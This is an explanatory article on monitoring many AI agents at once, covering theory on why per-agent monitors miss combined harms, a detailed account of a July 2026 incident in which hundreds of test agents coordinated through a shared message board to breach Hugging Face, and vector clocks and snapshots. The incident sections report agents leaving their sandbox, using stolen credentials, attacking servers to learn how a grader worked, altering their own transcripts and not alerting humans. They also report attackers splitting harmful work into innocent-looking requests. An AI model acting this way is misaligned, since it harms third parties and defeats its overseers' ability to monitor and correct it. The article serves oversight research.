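# Safety properties of many AI agents at once, and how to monitor them

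## What is a harm that no single agent's record shows?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as searching files, sending mail, running code or moving money. Organisations often run many agents at once, with shared budgets, databases and customers, but safety checks usually cover one agent at a time. Each agent can follow its own rules and pass its check even though the agents together spend more than anyone approved or reveal a fact that none of them revealed alone.

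Since the late 1970s, engineers of distributed systems (programs that run on several machines and communicate by messages) have studied how to determine the state of the whole system when each machine holds only its own part. Much of what they proved applies directly to AI agents, because it depends on which records a checker can read and not on what kind of program produced them.

### One office, several agents

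A wholesaler might use several copies of an AI model to do its office work. One orders stock, another pays suppliers, a third answers customers' mail, and a few more look after the databases. Each is an agent instance, which is a running copy of a model with its own context (the text it works from), tools and task. A session is a bounded exchange between a user or program and an AI service, such as a chat that a customer opens to ask about a delivery and then closes.

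A trace is the ordered record of events of one agent instance or one session. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) includes the user's messages, the agent's messages and tool calls, and the results of those calls, but excludes the model's internal reasoning.

A monitor is a program that reads such events, during a run or after it, and reports whether a stated property holds, such as "no payment without an earlier approval for that same invoice". Checking an actual run against a property written in formal notation is called runtime verification. Proving that no possible run could violate the property is much harder, and Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can do this for every agent that has a general-purpose computer among its tools.

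A gatekeeper has more power than a monitor because an agent's action takes effect only after the gatekeeper approves it. The Indian Express reported that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a simple gatekeeper in 2026. One AI system reviews each action that an agent proposes and, if the action looks harmful, halts the run until a person has looked at it. METR listed several ways this can fail, including when an action falls outside the review criteria. An action that does harm only in combination with another agent's action will fall outside any criteria written for single actions.

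Even with one agent, a single event is seldom enough to identify a harm. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a transfer may be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion because nobody approved it. A monitor with the agent's whole trace can check this history. When the relevant history is split between two agents' traces, checking either trace alone is not enough.

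### Five ways for acceptable parts to make an unacceptable whole

In the wholesaler's office this can happen as follows.

- A total passes a limit. Three agents each order stock for €4,000, within the €5,000 that each may spend, and the budget for the month was €10,000.
- Two states hold at the same time. One agent has the order database offline for maintenance while another has the backup copy offline.
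- Actions of different agents occur in a bad order. One agent deletes a closed account before another has copied its invoices to the archive.
- Pieces of information combine. One agent tells a caller the total pay of a team of five, another tells the same caller the total for four of them, and subtraction gives the fifth salary.
- Agents that should be independent influence one another. Two agents each review a large payment, and the second has read the first one's verdict in a shared notes file.

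A global property is true or false of a single joint run, so the combined traces of all the agents in that run are enough to check it. A hyperproperty is a property of a set of traces, and checking it requires comparing them. For example, detecting whether one reviewer's verdicts depended on the other's may require looking at how their verdicts vary across many separate payments.

It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. Discussing the July 2026 breach, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part, Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss coordination that is visible only at the group level. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) examined 900 recorded runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results together. This kind of harm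 can have the same structure, and the figure shows that such steps are common in tool use. But the tasks were harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often harm occurs.

### Two agents and one forbidden pair

Only agent 1 can take the order database offline (action *a*), and only agent 2 can take the backup offline (action *b*). The wholesaler permits either action in a run, but not both. Each agent has its own monitor, which reads only that agent's trace, and the run passes if neither monitor raises an alarm.

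The rule permits a run in which agent 1 does *a* and agent 2 does nothing, so monitor 1 has to accept a trace that contains *a*, or it would reject a harmless run. Monitor 2 has to accept *b* for the same reason, since the rule also permits a run in which only agent 2 acts. When both agents act, each monitor receives the same trace as when the other agent was idle, so it gives the same verdict. Both monitors therefore accept a run that contains the forbidden pair.

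Letting the monitors decide partly at random hardly helps. Suppose the two monitors together raise a false alarm on at most 1% of the harmless runs of each type. Then monitor 1 rejects *a* at most 1% of the time and monitor 2 rejects *b* at most 1% of the time, so the chance that either one flags the forbidden pair is at most 2%.

The proof does require agent 1's trace to be the same whether or not agent 2 acts. If agent 2 had told agent 1 that the backup was down, the message would appear in agent 1's trace and monitor 1 could use it. Separate monitors therefore have some evidence to use when agents coordinate openly, but none when two agents unaware of each other collide by accident.

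Franco and Gershenson extend the argument to agents that run programs, in two versions. The first concerns approving agents in advance. They build matching pairs of senders and receivers. Sender 1 transmits the number 1, and receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it gets a 1. Sender 2 and receiver 2 do the same with the number 2. Sender 1 is harmless with receiver 2, and sender 2 is harmless with receiver 1, so a list of approved agents that allows every safe pair has to contain all four. But that list also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, so no such list can allow every safe pair and block every dangerous one. A run-time monitor might still catch the dangerous pairs, because the receiver's own trace shows its request to run the dangerous program.

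Their other version removes that chance. One agent runs a program that only disguises its input with some arithmetic and passes the result on. The other agent runs a program that undoes the disguise and computes what the dangerous program would have computed. Neither program behaves like the dangerous one, so two monitors that could recognise every equivalent of it would still let both requests pass. Splitting the steps between two agents shifts the difficulty from what a monitor can compute to what each monitor can see. But the construction depends on defining "dangerous" narrowly, as computing exactly the same function as a known bad program. The second agent's program contains nearly all of that function, so a monitor with a broader definition might well stop it. The database example doesn't have this weakness, because taking a backup offline isn't suspicious.

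Spera makes the same point in its simplest form. Two capabilities are each harmless, but a third, forbidden capability becomes available only when both are present. Spera concedes that the mathematics is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied privilege escalation through combined capabilities for decades.

### Which rules separate monitors can check exactly

The example generalises to a condition that covers every rule and any number of agents. If we ignore the order of events for now, a joint run of two agents is a pair of traces (*t*₁, *t*₂), and a rule is a set *P* of permitted pairs. Monitor 1 accepts some set *A*₁ of traces, and monitor 2 accepts some set *A*₂. A run passes when both monitors accept, so the set of passing runs is the product *A*₁ × *A*₂, which contains every pair with *t*₁ in *A*₁ and *t*₂ in *A*₂. This is true however sophisticated the monitors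 are.

If *P* is a product of permitted local traces, two monitors can decide the rule without error, each accepting one of the factors. If *P* is not a product, the monitors must either pass a run outside *P*, and so miss a violation, or refuse a harmless run inside *P*.

A rule *P* is a product exactly when it permits every mixture of two permitted joint runs, where a mixture combines agent 1's trace from one run with agent 2's trace from the other. To see why permitting every mixture is enough, let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the sets of traces that agents 1 and 2 produce in permitted runs. Any pair drawn from these sets is a mixture of two permitted runs, so *P* permits it, which makes *P* the product of *A*₁ and *A*₂. A budget of €10,000 is not a product, because the stock agents may spend €6,000 and €4,000, or €4,000 and €6,000, but the mixture in which each spends €6,000 breaks the limit.

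*Automata on Distributed Alphabets* (Mukund, 2011) proves the version in which order counts. Its monitors are automata, machines with a finite memory that read a sequence of actions and then accept or reject it. Each automaton reads only its own component's actions, and the team accepts a sequence when all its members do. If a single automaton reading every action could recognise a set of sequences, a team can recognise it exactly if the set contains every sequence in which each component's actions match, in order, that component's actions in some member of the set. In one example, one component performs action *a* and another performs *b*, and they may act once each or twice each, in any order. The sequence *abb* is not permitted, but its single *a* also occurs in *ab* and its two *b*s occur in *aabb*, so no team can reject *abb* without also rejecting a permitted sequence.

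Rules about the order in which unconnected agents act fail the test. If the invoices must reach the archive before the account is deleted, the good run and the bad run leave the same two local records, one of copying and one of deletion. Adding reliable clock times to the records doesn't fix this. Copying at 10:02 and deleting at 10:05 is fine, and so is copying at 10:07 and deleting at 10:10. But copying at 10:07 and deleting at 10:05 loses the invoices, even though each of those records also appears in a good run. A timetable that allows copying only before noon and deletion only after it does pass the test, because it is a product, meaning that each agent's record can be checked separately. However, it also forbids many harmless runs.

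The limit applies to monitors whose verdicts nobody compares, and even a little comparison weakens it. Mukund shows that if one judge may look at the final states of all the automata together, the team can recognise any finite union of products. The database rule is a union of two products, one in which agent 1 is idle and agent 2 may do anything, and one in which agent 1 does *a* and agent 2 is idle, so the judge needs only one bit from each monitor to check it.

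Comparing the components' states only at the end can fail when a rule applies separately to each round of a long run. Suppose the two components must act equally often in each round, either once or twice, and each round ends with a joint action. A union of any fixed number of products fails to enforce this rule on a long enough run, because the final states cannot hold enough information about all the earlier rounds. Components that exchange their states at every joint action can enforce the rule with three local states each.

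### Detecting afterwards, detecting in time, preventing

After a run ends, an investigator can collect all the traces and compare them without time pressure. To check the database rule, they only need to search one trace for *a* and the other for *b*. They can use the result to assign responsibility and guide repairs, but the check comes too late to prevent the databases from being offline together.

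A monitor that works during the run has incomplete traces, and the reports it receives may arrive late. If it learns of *a* and then of *b*, it can raise an alarm then and shorten the outage. This helps a good deal if the harm grows with time, but not at all if the second action was itself the harm, as with the fifth salary.

Even with a single agent, monitors detect some attacks too late to give advance warning. Kekatos and colleagues ran five general rules over recorded runs of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in a benchmark where attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads. Of 1,931 successful attacks, the rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4%, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. An investigator reviewing the runs afterwards would therefore count about 70% of the attacks as detected, but the rules gave advance warning of only the first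 group, typically by a single tool call. The rules also raised alarms in 29.3% of 123 runs without any attack, so enforcing them would have stopped a lot of legitimate work.

To prevent harm, a monitor must decide whether to allow an action before it takes effect, and must be able to enforce that decision. A gatekeeper that checks each call before letting it through could still have blocked the 17.7%, for which an alarm to a human would have come too late. But blocking single actions does not guarantee a good outcome. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In one study it describes, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks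 both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. That result comes from one benchmark of transactional tasks and has not yet been replicated.

With several agents, the information needed to block a harmful event and the power to block it can also belong to different gatekeepers. *Decentralized Supervisory Control with Communicating Supervisors Based on Top-Down Coordination Control* (2014) restates a condition for this from control theory: for every event that would take a run outside the permitted set, at least one local supervisor must be able to block the event and must know without ambiguity that it should. Here, agent 2's gatekeeper can block *b* but has no information about *a*, while agent 1's gatekeeper knows about *a* but cannot block *b*. The time needed to check the condition grows polynomially with the number of states of the system but exponentially with the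 number of supervisors.

A gatekeeper can block some safe actions without causing harm, so the wholesaler can solve the problem without any communication. It can give only agent 1 the right to go offline, just as it can split a budget into fixed quotas. The permitted runs then form a product, so separate gatekeepers can enforce the rule perfectly. The drawback is that agent 2 can never service the backup, even if the order database stays up all week.

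## Has such a harm occurred with real AI agents?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found one another through a shared server and divided the work among themselves. The case is a well-documented but mixed example. Much of the coordination became clear only when investigators combined the records of more than a thousand agents, but many of those records showed misconduct on their own, and OpenAI staff had noticed some of the misconduct weeks before the attack.

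Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers April to July, including OpenAI's own response. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It concentrates on 7 to 13 July and draws on the agents' messages and transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one agent's run, including the model's written reasoning about what to do next. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact non-public information, and the investigators did not check OpenAI's account of its own conduct.

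### How the agents came to share a message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment that OpenAI had tried to close off from the internet and from other agents. But all the agents could fetch software packages from the same repository, which did not keep its users' activity separate.

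Many of the tasks may have had no solution. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks were never solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to use the board the longer they spent on a task.

The habit began in training, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found similar notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the repository.

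OpenAI staff saw signs of this on several occasions:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access. | OpenAI's report mentions no response. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a network scan. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the repository as a message board and as a route through the network. | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. |
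| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic brought the repository down. Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. | They took the repository offline, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt it. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems. | They stopped ExploitGym and, a day later, connected the agents to the Hugging Face breach. |

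The rebuild also unintentionally erased the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the board existed or that communication between agents mattered. OpenAI concedes in a public post about the incident that it had not yet understood the wider implications of the board and the internet access when testing resumed.

### The attack, 8 to 13 July

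After the restart OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July some of them found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt repository. At about 23:00 UTC an agent that had concluded its task was impossible wrote the first post on the main board, asking for ideas. Three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber filters switched off.

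The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject such answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it found an interest in the grader in 97 of them.

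On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning it got private data from a Hugging Face server. Another agent reproduced the attack and shared it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. At about 16:00 UTC an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. In all, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and used an account belonging to a customer of another company.

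Activity fell sharply from about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between the restart and 19 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The 19 July alert concerned a separate intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the breach. OpenAI announced its agents' role in the breach on 21 July.

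### Visible in one agent's transcript

The July agents left much more evidence in their own records than the two agents in the database example. Agents that read the board had other agents' messages in their transcripts, and agents that attacked Hugging Face had their own commands in theirs.

The agents' reasoning text was often explicit too. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". Some agents submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under harmless-looking descriptions. Wijk and colleagues searched every transcript for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which did so.

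Checking each agent separately would therefore have caught much of the dangerous behavior. OpenAI's coding product has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines any tool call that needs special permissions and decides whether to allow it. OpenAI ran this mode on a set of transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. About 7% of the transcripts were also not fully reliable, because agents had altered small parts of them.

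Not every agent involved did something so obviously wrong. On the evening of 11 July, one agent opened four files in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The files contained data that other agents had extracted from the company's production servers and put there, but this agent never accessed those servers itself. A reviewer might have become suspicious of the files' contents, but a rule about actions would probably not have flagged the agent, because reading a public dataset is ordinary for an agent.

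### Visible at the shared repository

Someone who looked at the right part of the repository would have noticed a problem without opening any transcript. That part held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Around 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent one another. A first inspection of the remaining entries suggested that less than 5% of them came from ordinary use of the repository.

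The messages were also terse but readable. Agents asked questions, shared results, assigned tasks and posted stolen credentials. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the traffic concerned the attack on Hugging Face. A monitor at the repository could have raised an alarm based on volume alone. Heavy traffic had already exposed the earlier intrusion when the server failed on 4 July.

It would have been much harder to tell from the repository who was doing what, because agents chose their own names and any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. To prevent impersonation, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could check that a message came from the holder of a given key. The keys could show that several messages came from the same holder, but not which run was behind a name. Wijk and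 colleagues were at first unsure whether each name always belonged to the same agent, and became more confident only after they had a nearly complete set of transcripts.

Besides the board, the agents exchanged messages in other parts of the repository and passed files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the repository during the attack. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

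### Visible only after joining the records

The investigators matched messages on the board to transcripts by searching for the action that had posted them. Their success depended heavily on having nearly all the transcripts. In early August, with about 285 transcripts, they could identify the author of only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. A more detailed search by OpenAI raised this to 6. At that stage they could describe the types of message and the conventions agents had developed, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was.

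OpenAI then gave them a larger set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. With these, they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had posted them, and another six to an agent in the set. The investigation took six days at OpenAI's offices and a lot of computing.

The board held names and messages, but the count of about 700 attackers comes from searching the transcripts for agents that took part in the attack or clearly prepared for it. Joining the records also showed when each agent found the board, first posted, and first took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% took part in the attack.

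The division of labour is another example. The agent that had started the main board handed its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task but a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The newer agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Many recipients then passed parts of their work to others. When the investigators picked 30 transcripts at random, 9 of the agents had received work that led back to the newer agent. Someone reading one of those transcripts would have seen a request from an unfamiliar agent, without knowing that it was part of a larger plan.

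The agents also made rules for sharing resources. A resource could have an "owner", and other agents could call for a hold or veto a proposed step. These rules did not always work well. For example, one agent announced a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before going ahead.

In the most surprising experiments, one agent risked its own result to produce information for others. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not observe the grading. Some agents that had nearly used up their budgets left scripts running that would report to the board when grading began. These agents gained nothing from the scripts and might have spoiled their own scores. In other experiments, agents tried to shut down the program they were supposed to attack, to find out whether the system would load a substitute that the group had prepared. If that failed, they were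 almost certain to fail their own tasks. Some agents recruited others for this work and pressed others to keep their promises.

On its own, such a run could look like a clumsy agent breaking its own task. The agent often mentioned helping other agents in its reasoning, so a careful reader of that one transcript could have learned the motive. But to explain what the run was for, the reader would also have needed the transcripts of the agents that planned the experiment and of those that later used the result.

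Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. They are cautious about how much the cooperation achieved overall, because the agents never found a general way to fool the grader during the period studied. Some of the coordination may only have distracted the agents.

Their figures also call for some caution. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The figure of 700 depends on their judgement of what counted as taking part.

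OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs that had produced the internal model and measured how often agents communicated without permission. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, became much more frequent as training went on. Detecting this trend requires comparing transcripts from different points in training.

### A failure to see or a failure to act?

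The July attack is only a partial example of a harm that no single record shows. OpenAI's test setup prohibited open internet access, contact with other agents and the use of stolen credentials. Each rule covers one agent's behaviour, so a separate monitor for each agent could in principle have enforced it. The forbidden pair of database actions was different, because either action alone was allowed. In July many agents individually broke the rules, and their cooperation made the attack larger and harder to stop.

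Better observation probably would not have been enough either. News coverage such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the observation in May and the alert in June. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, responders correctly identified both the message board and its use as a route through the network. The run continued even though they had this essential fact.

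The other explanation still has some merit, because staff who learn that a test run is using an odd channel may judge it less serious than staff who learn that hundreds of agents are organising themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large the group was on 27 June, because the rebuild erased the messages and the investigators received only one transcript from before it. There was already some coordination to find, since that transcript, from 26 June, describes agents with different tasks helping one another and seems to mention one agent coordinating others.

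The failure to act matters more in late June, when staff knew about the board and let the run continue, while the failure to see matters more between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI says its monitoring of reasoning text had focused on internal use of its models for coding, not on research runs, and nothing in either report suggests that anyone was reading the new board during the attack.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI has since paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold. It has also extended automated monitoring of reasoning text and tool use to the training and testing of its most capable models. For the most severe alerts, staff receive a call at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI claims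 that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Critics had been asking for a fuller explanation since July. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described a 13-point list of questions from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later became one of the three independent investigators. One question was whether the two models had colluded, which the August reports largely settle. Agents running each model used the board, and one GPT-5.6 agent took a credential from it and read protected data at Hugging Face. Fortune also noted that OpenAI had not explained how failures in its internal controls might have allowed the attack. The August report answers this only in part. It states the decision of 27 June but not the reasons for it, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

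OpenAI's claim about the new monitoring is also not independently verified, because the outside investigation did not cover safeguards or planned repairs. Even if the claim is right, a day's warning is much less than the two weeks that the June alert gave. The rule that staff should pause when in doubt may therefore matter more than the extra monitoring. OpenAI plans to escalate when it detects unauthorised coordination across agents and runs, which would directly address the June failure. However, its report does not explain how a monitor would combine the agents' records to measure that coordination.

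### Other boards, and a campaign in small steps

OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved in the July board had been creating several kinds of improvised board since at least May. After 13 July, another set of agents rediscovered the main board and adopted its system of signed messages. The investigators also say that similar boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, and link to a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. These cases suggest that the behaviour can recur wherever agents share a place to write, but they don't show how common it is.

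People can also divide harmful work among AI sessions on purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. It split the attacks into small technical tasks and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, so each request looked legitimate.

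This is closer to the database example than the July attack was. Security testers scan networks and try passwords every day, so one such request gives a monitor little reason to flag it. The requests look more suspicious together, when the same operators move from scanning a network to copying its private data. But a service that could verify whether the network's owner had agreed to the test could have refused the first scan without combining requests.

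## How can a monitor reconstruct one moment across agents that share no clock?

To check a joint condition such as "both databases are offline", a monitor has to work out which of the agents' states existed at the same time. Sorting records by timestamp is unreliable because each machine uses its own clock, and clocks disagree. Between 1978 and 1988, computer scientists developed a better method, which orders events by whether one could have influenced another. It works as long as every influence between agents travels in a message that the monitor can trace, which is often not the case with AI agents.

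### Why sorted logs mislead

Suppose the wholesaler wants to let both agents service their databases, but never at the same time. It creates a permission token, a digital permit that exists in only one copy. An agent may take its database offline only while it holds the token, and must bring the database back online before passing the token on.

Agent 1 sends the token at 10:00:05 and agent 2 receives it one second later. But agent 2's clock is three seconds slow, so it logs the arrival at 10:00:03. If a monitor merges the two logs and looks up who held the token at 10:00:04, it finds two holders and raises a false alarm about a joint state that never existed.

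Clock errors can also hide real violations. Suppose the agents ignore the token, and agent 2 takes the backup offline at 10:04 while the order database is down from 10:00 to 10:05. If agent 2's clock is three minutes fast, its log records 10:07, and the two outages no longer appear to overlap.

Sorting reports by when they reach the monitor is no safer. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) gives the example of a central scheduler that grants requests in the order they arrive. One process sends the scheduler a request and then messages a second process, which responds by sending the scheduler its own request. The second request can arrive first because messages take different lengths of time to arrive.

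### Happened-before

Lamport's solution was to define order without using physical clocks at all. His relation happened-before, written →, is the smallest relation that meets three conditions:

- If *x* and *y* are events of the same agent and *x* comes first, then *x* → *y*.
- If *x* is the sending of a message and *y* is the receipt of that message, then *x* → *y*.
- If *x* → *y* and *y* → *z*, then *x* → *z*.

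Two events are concurrent if neither "happened before" the other, meaning that no chain of steps and messages leads from either one to the other. Concurrent events can occur an hour apart, but neither could have influenced the other.

Here is the token's handover as a diagram, with time running from left to right and diagonal lines for messages:

```
agent 1  --e1------e2-------e3----------->
                     \     /
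                      \   /
                       \ /
                        X
                       / \
                      /   \
                     /     \
agent 2  ----------f1-------f2-----f3---->
```

At the start, agent 1 holds the token and has the order database offline. Agent 1 brings the database back online (e1), sends the token to agent 2 (e2), and receives a routine report from agent 2 (e3). Agent 2 sends that report (f1), receives the token (f2), and takes the backup offline (f3).

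The chain e1 → e2 → f2 → f3 shows that the order database was back before the backup went down, whatever the clocks read. But e2 and f1 are concurrent, so the diagram could show either first.

### Vector clocks

A monitor has to work out this relation from the records. Lamport gave each agent a single counter. An agent increases its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message it sends. The recipient then moves its own counter past the value it receives. If *x* → *y*, then *x* gets the smaller number, but the converse is false. In the handover, f1 gets 1 and e2 gets 2, although the two events are concurrent.

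In 1988 Fidge, in *Timestamps in Message-Passing Systems That Preserve the Partial Ordering*, replaced the single number with a list of counters, one for each agent. This list is a vector clock. Schwarz and Mattern, in *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations*, note that several people invented it separately, and trace its first uses to database research in the early 1980s. Mattern's version has four rules:

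1. Every agent starts with a list of zeros.
2. At each event, an agent adds one to its own entry.
3. When it sends a message, it attaches the updated list.
4. When it receives a message, it adds one to its own entry, then compares its list with the attached one and keeps the larger value for each entry.

In the handover the rules give these values, with agent 1's entry written first:

| Event | Vector clock | How it arises |
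|---|---|---|
| e1 | [1, 0] | Agent 1 counts its first event. |
| e2 | [2, 0] | Agent 1 counts its second event and attaches [2, 0] to the token. |
| f1 | [0, 1] | Agent 2 counts its first event and attaches [0, 1] to the report. |
| f2 | [2, 2] | Agent 2 counts its second event, which gives [0, 2], and merges this with [2, 0]. |
| f3 | [2, 3] | Agent 2 counts its third event. |
| e3 | [3, 1] | Agent 1 counts its third event, which gives [3, 0], and merges this with [0, 1]. |

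One event happened before another exactly when their lists differ and no entry in the first event's list is larger than the matching entry in the second's. For example, e1 has the list [1, 0] and f3 has [2, 3], so e1 → f3. The events e3, with the list [3, 1], and f3 are concurrent, because e3's first entry is larger than f3's but its second is smaller.

The test works because each entry is a count. The list [2, 3] means that f3 and everything that could have influenced it are the first two events of agent 1 and the first three of agent 2. Each agent's events form a sequence, so knowing how many are in an event's past is enough to identify them. Comparing two lists therefore checks whether one event's past contains the other's.

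Fidge's original rule for receiving instead sets the sender's entry one higher than the value in the message, so f2 would get [3, 2]. His test also requires a strictly smaller entry, where Mattern's allows an equal one. Both versions recover the same order, even when messages arrive out of sequence. Fidge also handles agents that start during the run by treating a missing entry as zero.

Agents don't have to carry these lists while they work. If an investigator can match every receipt in the traces to its sending, a program can follow the arrows backwards from any event and count the events it reaches. Schwarz and Mattern describe an algorithm that does this in time proportional to the number of events in that event's past. This approach suits investigations after a run better than live monitoring, and large groups of agents don't have to attach long lists to every message.

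### Consistent cuts

A cut is a choice of one point in each agent's trace. It is consistent if no message arrives before the cut but leaves after it. The letters C and D mark two cuts of the same run:

```
agent 1  --e1--D---e2-C-----e3----------->
                     \     /
                      \   /
                       \ /
                        X
                       / \
                      /   \
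                     /     \
agent 2  ----------f1-C-----f2--D--f3---->
```

We can write a cut as a pair of numbers that count the events each agent has completed. In cut C, (2, 1), both messages have left and neither has arrived. This can happen, so C is consistent. In cut D, (1, 2), agent 2 has received the token, but agent 1 hasn't sent it and still holds it. This is the same impossible state with two holders that the sorted logs produced.

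A monitor can use vector clocks to do this check mechanically. It takes the vector clock of each agent's last event before the cut and checks that no entry exceeds the number of events the cut contains from the corresponding agent. D fails because agent 2's last event, f2, has the clock [2, 2], so it depends on two events of agent 1, but the cut contains only one.

There are 16 ways to choose a point in each trace. The token rules out (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 2) and (1, 3), because agent 2 can't receive it before agent 1 has completed two events. The report rules out (3, 0). The remaining 11 cuts are consistent, and each line in the following picture leads down from one cut to another with one more event:

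```
            (0,0)
            /   \
        (1,0)   (0,1)
        /   \   /
    (2,0)   (1,1)
        \   /
        (2,1)
        /   \
    (3,1)   (2,2)
        \   /   \
        (3,2)   (2,3)
            \   /
            (3,3)
```

These cuts form a lattice. For any two of them, taking the smaller number for each agent gives another consistent cut, and so does taking the larger. For example, (3, 1) and (2, 3) give (2, 1) and (3, 3). Any receipt in the larger combination is in at least one of the original cuts. That cut is consistent, so it also contains the sending, and therefore the larger combination does too. Any receipt in the smaller combination is in both original cuts, so both contain its sending, and therefore the smaller combination does too.

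Each of the nine paths from top to bottom is an order in which the six events could have occurred. The real run followed one of them, but the traces alone don't determine which.

Some facts are still certain. All nine paths go through (2, 1), so at some moment both messages were in transit. The order database is offline only in cuts that begin with 0, and the backup only in cuts that end with 3. Both would be offline only in (0, 3), which is not a consistent cut, so a monitor can establish without any reliable clock that the databases were never offline together.

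### Taking a snapshot during the run

A monitor that works during a run may record a consistent cut from time to time instead of keeping every event. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) gives an algorithm for doing this without stopping the agents.

Their own motivating example is a token that moves between two processes. If we record the sender while it holds the token, and record the channel a moment later when the token is on its way, the combined record contains two tokens. If we record the channel before the sending and the sender after it, the record contains none. The algorithm avoids both errors with markers, which are special messages that separate what an agent sent before recording its state from what it sent afterwards. It has three rules:

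- Any agent can start by recording its own state. Every agent that records its state then sends a marker along each outgoing channel before it sends anything else there.
- When a marker arrives at an agent that has not yet recorded its state, the agent does so before receiving anything more on that channel, and records the channel as empty.
- When a marker arrives at an agent that has already recorded its state, the agent records the channel's contents as the messages that arrived on it between that recording and the marker.

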